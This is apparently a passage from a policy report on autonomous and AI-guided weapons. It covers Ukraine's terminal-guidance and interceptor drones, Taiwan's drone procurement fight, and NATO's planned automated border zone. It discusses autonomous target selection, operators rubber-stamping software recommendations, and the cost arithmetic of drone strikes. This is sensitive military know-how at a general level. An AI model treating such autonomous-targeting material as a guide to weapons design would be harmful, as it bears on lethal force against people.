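Guidance is cheap enough to be worth buying even if the true improvement is smaller. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs about $50 to $100 and contains a camera and a small computer. If a drone costs $500 without the module and has a 15 per cent success rate, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. Adding a $100 module and raising the success rate to 75 per cent would cut the cost per hit to $800. The module would still pay for itself if it raised the success rate to only 20 per cent.

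### Why the software came two years after the invasion

Ukraine was probably in most danger in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, when Russian columns approached Kyiv. Human pilots flew the small drones that its soldiers and volunteers adopted. In 2023, the physicist Nazar Bigun started a volunteer group that eventually made 200 ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drones a month. He turned to terminal guidance after pilots at the front reported that their attacks were failing more often, and he co-founded NORDA in 2024. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones the same year.

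The invasion led Ukraine to build millions of drones, and Russian countermeasures then led it to automate part of their flight. Some of the delay in automating was probably technical, because developers needed cheap onboard computers and a lot of combat footage to train their software.

An army can want drones that work under jamming without fearing for its country's existence. Russia started the war and could end it by withdrawing, yet it has adopted similar technology. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator.

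Fibre-optic drones solve part of the jamming problem without removing the pilot from the final approach. Both sides fly these drones, which send video and receive commands through a trailing cable that jammers cannot disrupt. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, so it suits only some missions.

Fear of defeat explains how quickly Ukraine has adopted autonomous weapons better than it explains the technology itself. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, said in 2025 that Ukraine had to field AI-powered drones quickly and in large numbers or risk losing the war. Frontline units test prototypes in real attacks and tell the developers what went wrong. Dev.ua's *The Armed Forces of Ukraine approved the concept of using AI* reports that the army has made this more formal by approving an official approach and forming units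 to test AI in combat. In Horowitz's theory, adopting a new weapon requires this kind of reorganisation, and few armies would do it so fast in peacetime.

A shortage of soldiers is another reason for Ukraine to adopt autonomy. CSIS calls replacing people on the battlefield "an existential necessity" for Ukraine because Russian forces are so much larger. Terminal guidance still requires a pilot for every flight, but it lets each crew do more. If the success rate rises from 15 to 75 per cent, a crew needs a fifth as many flights for each hit. New operators can learn the automatic functions in between half an hour and a day.

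### Terminal guidance and interceptor drones

Terminal guidance is now in daily use, although most drones still lack it. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 equalled about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 modules. Drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds, according to The New York Times. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) still described Ukraine's drones as mostly flown by pilots.

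Drones using the software have also hit targets deep inside Russia. Ukraine said that drones which struck Russian military aircraft used AI to find and hit their targets after losing signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that reportedly made up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone when CSIS studied it, but a person mostly steered the final approach. One operator described targets more than 1,250 kilometres away and mission plans of 15 to 20 pages.

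Interceptor drones are the other widespread use of AI in the air. Russia sends large numbers of fairly cheap attack drones at Ukrainian cities, and Ukraine would run out of air-defence missiles if it fired one at each. An interceptor is a small, fast drone that rams the attacker or explodes beside it. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, interceptors accounted for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills by 2026, with success rates as high as 95 per cent when AI assisted. The outlet has government backing, and the 95 per cent figure probably reflects a good unit in favourable conditions.

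The speed of attack drones is a reason to automate interception, largely separate from jamming. A pilot has to steer one fast object into another while watching a small screen. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 20 seconds, and a jet-powered one at 450 covers it in eight. Kryzhanivska reports that Russia used dozens of jet drones in its recent daytime attacks.

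The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *AI-driven army* confirms that interceptors use AI to acquire and engage their targets. But most interceptors in service should not be considered autonomous weapons. In April 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press (2026) that wider deployment of autonomous interceptors was still to come.

The argument for automatic defence against objects applies to these interceptors as well as to Iron Dome, but over Ukraine the software would also have to recognise Ukrainian drones and crewed aircraft.

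### Drones that search, robots with guns and plans on paper

Drones that look for their own targets are much rarer. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has trained software that lets a drone search for, identify and hit a stationary object, such as an oil-storage tank, without a pilot. The drone would be an autonomous weapon if planners sent it to a refinery to hit any tank it found, but not if they sent it to destroy one particular tank.

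Another company, ZIR System, told CSIS that it wants a drone to search a zone, find targets and attack them without any communication. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reported in October that Ukraine was testing drones that find, follow and destroy their targets. The soldiers it interviewed said that people still decide whether to attack. Work on groups of drones that coordinate with each other has progressed more slowly, and the ministry still describes swarms as pilot projects.

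People mostly control Ukraine's armed ground robots remotely. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Some of the vehicles carried machine guns, and operators steered all of them by hand. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has since said that ground robots supported more than 20,000 missions in three months of 2026. That total includes supply runs and medical evacuations as well as combat, so it gives little indication of how many robots fired weapons.

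The boldest plans have only been announced. In September 2026 Fedorov, whom Zelenskyy had dismissed as defence minister in July, launched an initiative called the "Army of Robots". *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that he illustrated it with an AI-generated video of hypothetical machines. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Ukrainian defense minister unveils 'Army of Robots'* reports that he aims to have a humanoid robot kill a Russian soldier within six months. Tsvok's plan for a single AI system that recommends decisions across the whole front might matter more than Fedorov's, but he expects it to take three to five years.

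### What officials promise and what the rules require

Ukrainian officials usually promise to keep a human in the loop, and most also want more autonomy. In a 2025 submission to the UN, the Government of Ukraine listed "fully autonomous weapon systems operating without human intervention" among the risks of an AI arms race. That December, The New York Times quoted Fedorov as wanting to encourage "every stage of autonomy". In Ukrinform's *Deputy commander-in-chief of AFU* (2026), Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, says the future of the battlefield depends on automated decision-making.

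Tsvok has made both arguments. He told the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival" but that the aim was efficiency, not "100% autonomy". Euromaidan Press reports his assurance that a human makes the final decision. He was less certain when he spoke to Hunder, and suggested that AI might eventually outpace people, who would then slow decisions down. He did not say what Ukraine would do in that case.

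Part of the difficulty is vocabulary. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and that its military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" almost interchangeably. The armed forces' 2024 doctrine defines an unmanned system as one that can work "autonomously, remotely, or in accordance with a pre-set plan", as quoted in Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026). This definition does not distinguish a robot that a soldier steers from one that picks its own targets. The defence ministry has also written of "remotely operated autonomous weapon systems".

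There is little evidence of a written rule. UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026 that current ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both could be true if the prohibition is an internal order. Such an order would bind soldiers, but the ministry could relax it without public debate, much as South Korea's could.

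The International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* explains that Ukraine's approach to AI regulation leaves out defence because limits would put the country at a disadvantage against its invader. International humanitarian law still applies, and a 2017 ministry order sets out how the armed forces should follow it.

### Approving a target the pilot can't see

Ukraine's use of autonomy has gone further than its official language. In the Borysivka attack, people found the building, checked it against a map and only then let the software take over. By October 2026, software was also finding targets for pilots. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *Found it, hit it, already without an operator*, quote someone who praised the system because the AI had spotted a target a kilometre away and marked it with a square, when the pilot might not see it.

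This saves time and probably finds targets that a tired pilot would miss. But when the pilot can see only a square around a few grey pixels, approving a target is mostly a judgment about how reliable the software has been, rather than about the target itself. Flying closer would give the pilot a better view, but would bring the drone into the jamming that the software is meant to avoid. The Cipher Brief warns that operators may "rubber-stamp" recommendations that they can no longer meaningfully check, as at least one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender.

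Some lawyers think it is no longer realistic to require a human to approve every lethal attack. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls this requirement "effectively dead, a casualty of the war in Ukraine". It proposes that commanders instead take responsibility for choosing the software and for marking on a map where it may operate.

This goes too far as a description of 2026, since most Ukrainian drones still have pilots and most terminal guidance begins only after a person has chosen the target. It has some merit as a proposal, because a commander who knows that a strip of ground contains only enemy positions can make a better judgment about that strip than a pilot can about a target that appears as a few pixels. But the front also runs through villages where some residents have stayed, and a map drawn in the morning would not show civilians who leave their cellars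 later that day.

### Reasons for restraint

Ukraine depends on governments and companies that say they want people to stay in control of weapons. Britain's defence ministry helps fund Tsvok's centre. Quantum Systems, a German company that has supplied more than 500 reconnaissance drones, told CSIS that final decisions should remain under direct human control, and Schmidt has also stressed human oversight. A well-documented massacre by a Ukrainian drone could lose the country enough support to outweigh the drone's gains at the front.

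Evidence that partners have made their help conditional on human control is harder to find. They also benefit from Ukraine's experiments, because Kyiv shares battlefield data with allied countries that want to train their own software. If their expectations restrain Ukraine, it is probably because officials anticipate a scandal, not because anyone has threatened to cut off aid.

The practical reasons are easier to see. Ukrainian and Russian troops use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and both drive captured ones. Software that correctly recognises a type of tank may be unable to distinguish a Ukrainian one from a Russian one. Even in NORDA's simple test, when Janusz turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the system briefly showed the van as a target he could lock on to, and he steered away.

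Fog, snow and darkness also make recognition unreliable, as do the inflatable tanks and fake guns that both armies put out as decoys. LB.ua's *Development can no longer be stopped* (2026) discusses such decoys as a response to AI guidance now that jamming may be losing its effect. CSIS reports that good software can detect decoys that fool the human eye, but that developers must keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods. ZIR's software recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. Soldiers on both sides drive these cars and minivans, as do the people who still live near the front.

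Bondar said in an interview about her study that ethics was not Ukraine's first priority and that keeping a human in the loop was more of a safety measure (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). If Ukraine keeps human pilots mainly because the software might hit its own troops, it will have less reason to keep them as the software improves.

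## Taiwan: drones against an invasion fleet

Taiwan wants many of the same machines Ukraine has been using, but for a war that has not started and would begin at sea. In June 2026 its government proposed buying more than 208,000 attack drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats by the end of 2031. At the end of September the government was still waiting for the legislature to approve the first large sum for them. The most autonomous weapon Taiwan already has is a radar-hunting drone it designed itself.

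### A few hours to stop a fleet

China has about 60 times Taiwan's population and the world's largest navy by number of ships. But its army can't use its numbers on the island until it lands, and it is vulnerable while it crosses. At 15 knots, or about 28 kilometres an hour, a ship would cross the strait at its narrowest point, 130 kilometres, in under five hours. An invasion would take longer, because the ships would leave from several ports, form up and then unload under fire. Satellites would probably detect the preparations well in advance, but Taiwan's best chance to stop the landing would last only hours or days.

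Taiwan's commanders might have very little information during that time. China would probably begin by firing missiles at radars, airfields and headquarters, jamming radio links and cutting cables. Taiwan blamed Chinese vessels when the two undersea cables to its Matsu islands broke within a week of each other in February 2023. Residents had barely usable internet for about seven weeks.

An officer on the coast could lose contact with headquarters, with the drones, or with both. An officer who loses contact only with headquarters can still choose targets if permission was given in advance. Taiwan's defence ministry has planned for this, telling legislators in a December 2025 report that units should carry out their missions without waiting for orders if China attacked suddenly. That moves the decision to a more junior person. If the officer loses contact with the drones, nobody can steer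 them, and they are useless unless their software can find a ship.

Taiwan would also struggle to bring in more weapons during an attack. Ukraine receives supplies overland from Poland, but China's navy could stop ships bound for Taiwan. The ministry plans to raise its ammunition reserves from about 30 days' worth to 120, according to i-Media's *Cabinet passes 2026 supplementary budget* (2026). Most drones would likewise have to be on the island before the war began.

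### The American "Hellscape" idea

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told The Washington Post in June 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". Thousands of drones in the air, on the water and below it would attack the invasion fleet as it set out. Paparo wanted the drones to make the Chinese forces' lives miserable for a month, to give the rest of the American military time to arrive.

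The case for cheap drones begins with a shortage of expensive missiles. In January 2023 CSIS, a Washington research institute, published the results of 24 runs of a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on every side, but it succeeded when Taiwan fought without American help. The United States typically used up its best long-range anti-ship missile within the first week. These results support having many more weapons that can hit ships, but the game relied on missiles, submarines and bombers, so it did not test whether cheap drones would work.

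The best real-world evidence comes from the Black Sea, where Ukraine had almost no navy left. In early 2024, Ukrainian uncrewed boats sank a Russian missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks, and Russia moved much of its fleet further east. Several boats attacked each ship together. But people steered the boats by video over satellite links, which Taiwan might not have. The Russian ships were also mostly alone or in small groups, while an invasion fleet would have escorts, helicopters and drones of its own.

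Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in 2024 against copying Ukraine too closely. Many of the small drones that dominate the front there can't fly far enough to be useful in the strait, and their warheads are too weak to sink a large ship. The sea is also rough for much of the year, which is hard on small boats and light aircraft.

Planners care so much about drones that work without contact with an operator because jamming could greatly increase the number Taiwan needs. Suppose Taiwan needs three hits on each of 300 ships, or 900 hits. If half of its drones find a ship and one in ten of those gets past the ship's guns and jammers, 5 per cent hit and Taiwan needs 18,000 drones. If jamming cuts the links and only a tenth find a ship, 1 per cent hit and Taiwan needs 90,000. These percentages are guesses, but the number of drones needed is inversely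 proportional to the share that find a ship. Good software for finding ships without a link could therefore reduce the number needed by tens of thousands.

### What Taiwan has, and what it only plans to have

The Chien Hsiang is a radar-hunting loitering munition from the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology (NCSIST), the government's weapons developer. It works much like Israel's Harpy and is an autonomous weapon for the same reason. A truck carries 12 of them in launch boxes, and their reported range of up to 1,000 kilometres puts radars on the Chinese coast and well inland within reach. Press reports put the planned number at about 100, which is far too few for a hellscape but enough to force some Chinese air-defence crews to switch off their radars at a critical moment.

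The American drones Taiwan has ordered still have human operators. In June 2024 Washington approved the sale of up to 291 of Anduril's Altius-600M loitering munitions and up to 720 of AeroVironment's Switchblade 300s. Taiwan signed contracts for nearly 1,000 of these drones later that year. The Altius can fly for about four hours and more than 400 kilometres, and Anduril's software lets one person direct several at a time. The Switchblade is small enough for a soldier to carry. Its operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the dive. It would be useful against troops on a beach but could do little damage to a ship.

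Anduril announced its first deliveries to Taiwan in August 2025. Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, later described the company's drones as the culmination of the 2024 sale and a sign that the army was using uncrewed aircraft more.

Taiwan's uncrewed boats are at an earlier stage. NCSIST and several shipbuilders have shown prototypes, including the Endeavor Manta, an 8.6-metre boat that the shipbuilder CSBC unveiled in March 2025. CSBC advertises remote control by several kinds of radio link, operation in groups and AI that recognises targets. The AI could help a human operator or replace one, and CSBC's brochure description doesn't show which the navy wants.

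How autonomous Taiwan's next generation of drones becomes may depend on software. In June 2025 NCSIST signed an agreement with Auterion, an American company with German and Swiss roots, to use its operating system in Taiwanese drones. Auterion's products include terminal guidance of the kind Ukrainian pilots use against jamming, and software that coordinates groups of drones. The agreement gives Taiwan access to tested code, but it is not an order for drones. It also makes autonomy easier to change, since an update can add functions to drones already in storage.

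T-Dome, an air-defence network that President Lai Ching-te announced in October 2025, is still mostly a plan. It would connect radars with several layers of missiles, including the American Patriots and Taiwanese Sky Bows already in service, and its software would help match each incoming missile with a launcher. Officers would have a few minutes to respond to a ballistic missile from the Chinese coast, which is more than an Iron Dome crew gets at Sderot. But the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 900 short-range ballistic missiles alone. Firing two interceptors at each would take 1,800 interceptors, which would cost $7.2 billion at roughly $4 million each, the price of the newest Patriot missile. If dozens of missiles arrived at once, an officer would probably approve the software's plan as a whole.

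| System | Who chooses the target | Ordered | Delivered or in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien Hsiang | The weapon, among radars in a set area | About 100, by press reports | In service; number not public |
| Altius-600M | An operator | Up to 291 approved in 2024 | First deliveries in 2025 |
| Switchblade 300 | An operator | Up to 720 approved in 2024 | Deliveries due by 2026 |
| Coastal attack drones | Not public | 208,200 proposed; main funding pending in September 2026 | Initial force due in 2027 |
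| Uncrewed boats | Not public | 1,320 proposed; main funding pending in September 2026 | Prototypes |
| T-Dome | Not public | Some parts | Older batteries only |

i-Media quotes Huang Wen-chi, the ministry's head of strategic planning, as saying that the army began forming drone units in 2025 and deployed them after January 2026. He said the units mainly lack coastal surveillance drones, coastal attack drones and uncrewed boats. In terms of Horowitz's theory, Taiwan has started the organisational half of adoption before securing the money.

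### A year of argument over the money

In November 2025, Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) government asked for a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion). Two opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with Beijing, and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, have a joint majority in the legislature. On 8 May 2026 they passed a version capped at NT$780 billion, by 59 votes to none with 48 abstentions (Taipei Times, 2026). The law covers only arms purchases from the United States (Legislative Yuan, *Review Report on the Special Budget*, 2026).

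The cuts removed the home-built drones. A second Taipei Times (2026) report says they covered coastal surveillance drones and other uncrewed aircraft, along with NT$64 billion for joint research with the United States. In late May, legislators approved only NT$8.8 billion for the first year of spending under the new law, including NT$1.8 billion for American anti-armour drones, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency.

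The Cabinet tried again on 18 June with a separate NT$210 billion bill for drones. It covered 1,446 coastal reconnaissance drones, 208,200 coastal attack drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats, according to Focus Taiwan. The opposition responded with its own bill, which passed on 27 August by 60 votes to 50. That bill capped spending at NT$240 billion in principle but allowed more if the legislature agreed, Focus Taiwan reported.

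Both sides therefore say they want the drones, but they disagree over who controls the money. *Why is Taiwan's KMT calling for the government to spend billions more* (Lawrence Chung, 2026) explains that the KMT prefers ordinary budgets because they allow more scrutiny. The government wanted a special law so that it could sign long contracts with manufacturers. "We wanted A and they gave us D," Premier Cho Jung-tai complained, according to *Countersigning the drone act* (Hsieh Li-hui, 2026). He signed the opposition's act anyway on 11 September because he found nothing unconstitutional in it. *Cabinet countersigns the opposition's drone act* (PTS, 2026) reports that KMT legislators welcomed this but said signing was his duty.

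The opposition has a fair case for scrutinising the budget. Domino Theory's *Taiwan's legislature passes reduced special defense budget* notes that each of the two special defence budgets under the previous president came to about NT$240 billion, less than a third of what the legislature passed in May. Lai Shyh-bao, a KMT legislator, called it "emotional blackmail" to insist that nobody could cut a cent from NT$1.25 trillion. But the government also had reason to worry about the new act's scope. SET News's *KMT's drone bill covers everything for NT$40 billion a year* reports that defence minister Wellington Koo warned the KMT's draft was so broad, including support for industry and maintenance, that it could dilute the money for military purchases.

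The act sets a spending ceiling but doesn't release any money, so on 3 September the Cabinet requested funds in a supplementary budget. The budget totals NT$607.6 billion, including NT$145.7 billion for defence, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). About NT$55.9 billion of the defence money is for the coastal drones and boats, roughly a quarter of the June plan. According to Chin Ta-chun's *NT$145.7 billion defence supplement goes to the legislature* (2026), the legislature had yet to approve the budget on 30 September, when the ministry said it hoped to have an initial uncrewed force in 2027.

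T-Dome has had similar trouble. Chung Li-hua, in *Cabinet to restore NT$1.25tn proposal*, calculated that the May law and the drone bill left NT$260 billion of the original plan unfunded, including items such as T-Dome. The September request included only about NT$13 billion for seven weapons, among them a medium-altitude system against ballistic missiles. Another NT$64.5 billion was for two classified projects, whose contribution to air defence, if any, is unknown.

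The dispute did not stop all drone spending. In August, after a record delay of 266 days, the legislature passed an ordinary budget for 2026 that included NT$63.4 billion for drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). Janes, a defence publisher, reports that total defence spending proposed for 2027 is NT$1.12 trillion, up 4.4 per cent.

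Few governments face a clearer threat to their existence than Taiwan's, yet by September manufacturers had waited nearly ten months for the drone purchases, according to Huang. Because the danger lies in the future, Taiwan's parties can disagree about how soon it might come and whether weapons or talks are the better way to avoid it. In Ukraine, the invasion ended most such arguments. The threat to Taiwan's survival explains the kind of weapon the ministry chose much better than it explains the pace of buying.

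Dependence on the United States also shaped the result. When the legislature had to choose in May, it kept American weapons and cut Taiwanese ones, even though home-built drones would make the island less dependent on its ally. Industrial policy also played a part. Weng Yu-heng, a ministry official, said that removing domestic drones had created a gap in defence and limited opportunities for economic growth. Taiwan Security Monitor interprets the ministry's plan as an attempt to secure several years of domestic production.

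### Who would have to approve an attack?

Taiwan does not appear to have published any rule on human control of weapons, or an equivalent of the American directive. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, lists human autonomy among the principles that should guide government policy. The act is a framework law and doesn't specify who must approve an attack or what a drone may do after losing contact.

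SET News's *Opposition's "drone act" passes third reading* describes no such rule in the August drone act, which might have been an obvious place for one. The provisions it describes concern ministries' responsibilities, suppliers, certified parts and test sites. The 35 resolutions that legislators attached to the May budget included demands to the military about drones' "strike capabilities and survivability", according to Fang Wei-li's *Legislature okays NT$8.8bn arms fund* (2026). The other concerns Fang mentions are funding gaps and inconsistent costs.

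Taiwan may well require an officer to approve every drone strike without saying so publicly, since armies keep their rules of engagement secret. The American drones in its arsenal need an operator to choose a target. Taiwan is also excluded from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so it has had less occasion than other governments to state a public position.

Secrecy about whether a person must approve each attack may also have a military purpose. If Taiwan announced that approval was required, China would know that jamming the drones' communication links could stop the whole force. Announcing that drones could attack without approval would alarm allies and shipping companies.

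Taiwan's legislators and public are paying for a force of more than 200,000 attack drones, but they have no published standard for judging what its software should be allowed to do. Any internal rule could change without their knowledge, as in South Korea and Ukraine. The ministry could answer the most important questions without helping China. For example, it could say which rank may authorise drones to search for ships, and whether that permission expires, without revealing the drones' frequencies or software.

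### Cost, parts and crews

The June plan averages about NT$1 million (US$31,000) per drone or boat, though an ocean-going boat costs far more than a small attack drone. That average is still well below the price of the American systems. If Taiwan bought the maximum numbers at the estimated prices, each Altius would cost about $1 million and each Switchblade about $84,000, including launchers, training and support.

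Low-priced drones are little use if they are obsolete when the war comes. Ukrainian companies change their designs every few months in response to Russian jamming, while Taiwan might keep a drone in storage for years as its battery ages. The ministry's plan to reach a basic reserve by the end of 2027 and then add to it each year reduces this risk, as does software that the army can update. But buying gradually would leave Taiwan with fewer drones if China attacked early.

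Taiwan also wants to build them without Chinese parts, although China dominates the market for small drones and many of their components. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American manufacturer that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service, and Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone. In July 2025 China banned exports of goods with military uses to eight Taiwanese organisations, including NCSIST.

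The new drone act excludes suppliers from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and sets fines of up to NT$5 million (about US$157,000) for violations. Huang says the ministry wants to build up local production of navigation equipment, flight controls and chips. Taiwan's industry is well suited to making chips, but motors, magnets and batteries may be harder. Critics are right that avoiding Chinese parts will make each drone more expensive, but cheaper drones would be poor value if a blockade cut off their parts, and Chinese electronics might contain hidden weaknesses.

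Production would have to grow quickly. DSET, a Taipei think tank, estimated that Taiwan made only 8,000 to 10,000 drones in 2024. Delivering the planned 208,200 between August 2026 and the end of 2031 would take about 3,200 a month, roughly four times the 2024 rate. Ukraine built as many drones as the whole plan calls for in under six weeks in 2024. An industrial programme worth NT$44.2 billion is a second source of demand. Joe O'Connor of Taiwan Security Monitor says it covers about 100,000 drones, 48,750 of them for defence. It isn't clear how far these overlap with the later plan for 208,200.

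Taiwan also needs people to fly its drones. Suppose it wants to launch 20,000 during a five-hour crossing, and each flight occupies a pilot for half an hour. Each pilot could fly ten, so Taiwan would need 2,000 pilots with working links and safe places to sit. If one person could supervise ten drones at a time, 200 people would be enough. Conscripts have served a year instead of four months since 2024, which leaves more time for training, and Huang says that recruitment and retention have improved. But even without jamming, the army would still have a reason to put people "on the loop", supervising several drones at once instead of piloting each one.

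### Mistakes at sea before a war

In peacetime the Taiwan Strait is one of the world's busiest shipping routes, full of container ships and fishing boats, though it might be nearly clear of civilian ships during an invasion. China has also rehearsed carrying troops and vehicles on civilian car ferries. Software that recognises only warships would let those ferries through. If engineers trained it to attack ferries, it might hit one carrying ordinary passengers. Even in an invasion, hospital ships and shipwrecked sailors would keep their legal protection.

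In February 2024 two Chinese fishermen drowned near Kinmen, a Taiwanese island a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, when their boat capsized during a chase by Taiwan's coast guard. China then began regular coast guard patrols around the island. If an armed Taiwanese boat killed fishermen because of a software error, Beijing could use the deaths as a pretext for a much more serious response.

The Chien Hsiang poses a different danger because it can strike the Chinese mainland. If Taiwan launched it on a mistaken warning, Taiwan would have fired the first shots of the war. China might also attack the launch trucks early, and that risk would give Taiwan a reason to use the drones before losing them. Short-range coastal drones create less pressure to fire early, because most of them threaten China only if its ships come close. They are also easier to scatter and hide, so their crews can wait.

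Taiwan could lower the risk of an accident by keeping autonomous search switched off in an area until an officer declares it closed to civilian ships. Merchant traffic would probably leave soon after the shooting began. But the officer would need to know that the area was clear at a time when China had probably destroyed many of the radars that could show it.

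## Poland, the Baltic states and Finland: border defences and the landmine ban

Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland are at peace, like Taiwan, but they share land borders with Russia or its ally Belarus. So far they have built mostly concrete defences there, and many of the sensors and drones meant to go with them will not arrive before 2027. They have moved faster to regain the right to use anti-personnel mines. Between December 2025 and February 2026, all five left the treaty that bans them.

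### Ditches, bunkers and fences

Poland started East Shield, its programme of border fortifications, in 2024, and German army engineers have helped to build it since June 2026, according to DW's *German army helps Poland protect itself against Russia* (2026). Defence24's *300,000 anti-tank barricades are heading east* (2026) reports that by August Poland had secured about 100 kilometres of its most sensitive border sections and expected to pass 200 by the end of the year. That count includes storage sites, so the obstacles for some of the "secured" border are in nearby depots. Deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk counts another 270 kilometres as impassable because of swamp and forest, according to Lrytas' *Lenkija iki metų pabaigos ketina sustiprinti dar 200 km savo sienos* (2026).

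The three Baltic states are building a similar line together, which *The Baltic Defence Line* (Felstead, 2026) describes as a significant hardening of their borders. Estonia began buying bunkers in February (Höller, *Estonia begins buying hundreds of pop-up bunkers to fortify border with Russia*, 2026). It wants 600 by the end of 2027. About 150 will go to Ida-Viru County, in the north-east, according to Meduza's *Estonia plans to build 150 bunkers on border with Russia* (2026). Finland is fencing about 200 kilometres of its roughly 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and equipping the fence with cameras and sensors, mainly in case Russia steers migrants across.

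None of this attacks anybody. A ditch holds up a tank for a while, and soldiers have to make use of the delay.

### Who decides to shoot down a drone?

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down a few of them with missiles that cost far more than the drones. One Polish missile reportedly missed and damaged a house in the village of Wyryki.

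The first new equipment was American. *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank* (Hepburn, 2026) reports that after the incursions the US Army bought 50 Merops systems, which launch small interceptor drones from a truck and had already worked in Ukraine. By March 2026, American, Polish and Romanian soldiers were training on Merops and using it. Its manufacturer also makes the Bumblebee, the drone Lipa and Bober flew at Borysivka.

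Merops finds and classifies drones by itself, using radars, cameras and AI. It then sends each target to a local command post for "manual or automated decisions" (Kohanets, *NATO Deploys AI-Powered Merops System to Counter Russian Drone Threats Over Poland*). Merops can therefore apparently work with or without a person in the loop. The setting Polish crews use is not public.

Poland's own system, SAN, is much larger. Defense News (2026) reports that the government signed the contract, worth an estimated 15 billion złoty ($4.2 billion), on 30 January 2026 in response to the Russian incursions. Radars pick up a drone, other sensors detect its radio signals, and cameras help to identify it. According to Defence24, software called SanView combines their data and controls the weapons, which include laser-guided missiles. The defence ministry wants each fire platoon to "independently detect, track,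 identify, and engage targets", according to Defence24's *Anti-drone barrier for 15 billion PLN* (2026). "Independently" probably means without help from other units, not without the crew, but the ministry's description does not specify who authorises fire.

SAN also seems to be running late. In December 2025 Tomczyk expected the first capabilities in about six months and the full system in 24 months, according to The Aviationist (2025). In August 2026 the ministry expected the first three platoons, from the first of 18 batteries, by the end of the year.

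A person can contribute more to the decision to shoot in Poland than in an Iron Dome battery at Sderot. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover its first 60 kilometres inside Poland, so unless dozens arrive together, an officer has time to consider what lies beneath it. Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's land command told C4ISRNET (2026) that in peacetime governments now face the question "Do we shoot that drone down, where might it land". In a war, far fewer officers would hesitate to shoot down a drone carrying explosives towards a city.

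### NATO's "autonomous zone"

NATO wants to connect these national projects through its Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. In *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026), the American officer who led the initiative's design describes a strip along the border, divided into three layers, where mainly machines would operate. In the first layer, sensors on the ground and in the air would find and track Russian forces. In the second, cheap attack drones would disrupt them, and in the third, long-range missiles and drones would destroy what was left. Rosenberg says that drones, unlike soldiers, can be replaced. He also fully agrees that the plan resembles the American "Hellscape" concept for the Pacific.

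Rosenberg expects Russia to be able to threaten NATO's border within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine. He fears that Russia will seize territory before the allies can agree on a response. Estonia could survive the loss of one county, but if NATO let Russia keep it, Estonia would have lost the guarantee its survival depends on.

In January 2026 General Thomas Lowin, a senior NATO officer, said that decisions to use lethal weapons in the zone would "always be under human responsibility", according to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026). This commitment does not rule out strikes that nobody approved individually, because a commander can still be responsible for them.

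The allies have different rules on letting autonomous sensors fire weapons, which Gent named as one remaining hurdle. The differences matter because he wants sensors to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries", where effectors are the systems that shoot or jam. A Lithuanian sensor might then set off a Polish launcher. If Poland required an officer's approval, that officer would be judging a target from another army's data, perhaps without seeing the original image. Without that requirement, a Lithuanian error could cause a Polish strike. NATO planned its first cross-border test for the end of 2026, according to *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026).

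Lowin's interviewers reported an end-of-2027 target for the whole zone. The latest goal is only an initial capability against drones in 2027, Adamowski (2026) reports in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*. Teige (2026) adds in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* that eight countries would join first and that Latvia hosted trials in October.

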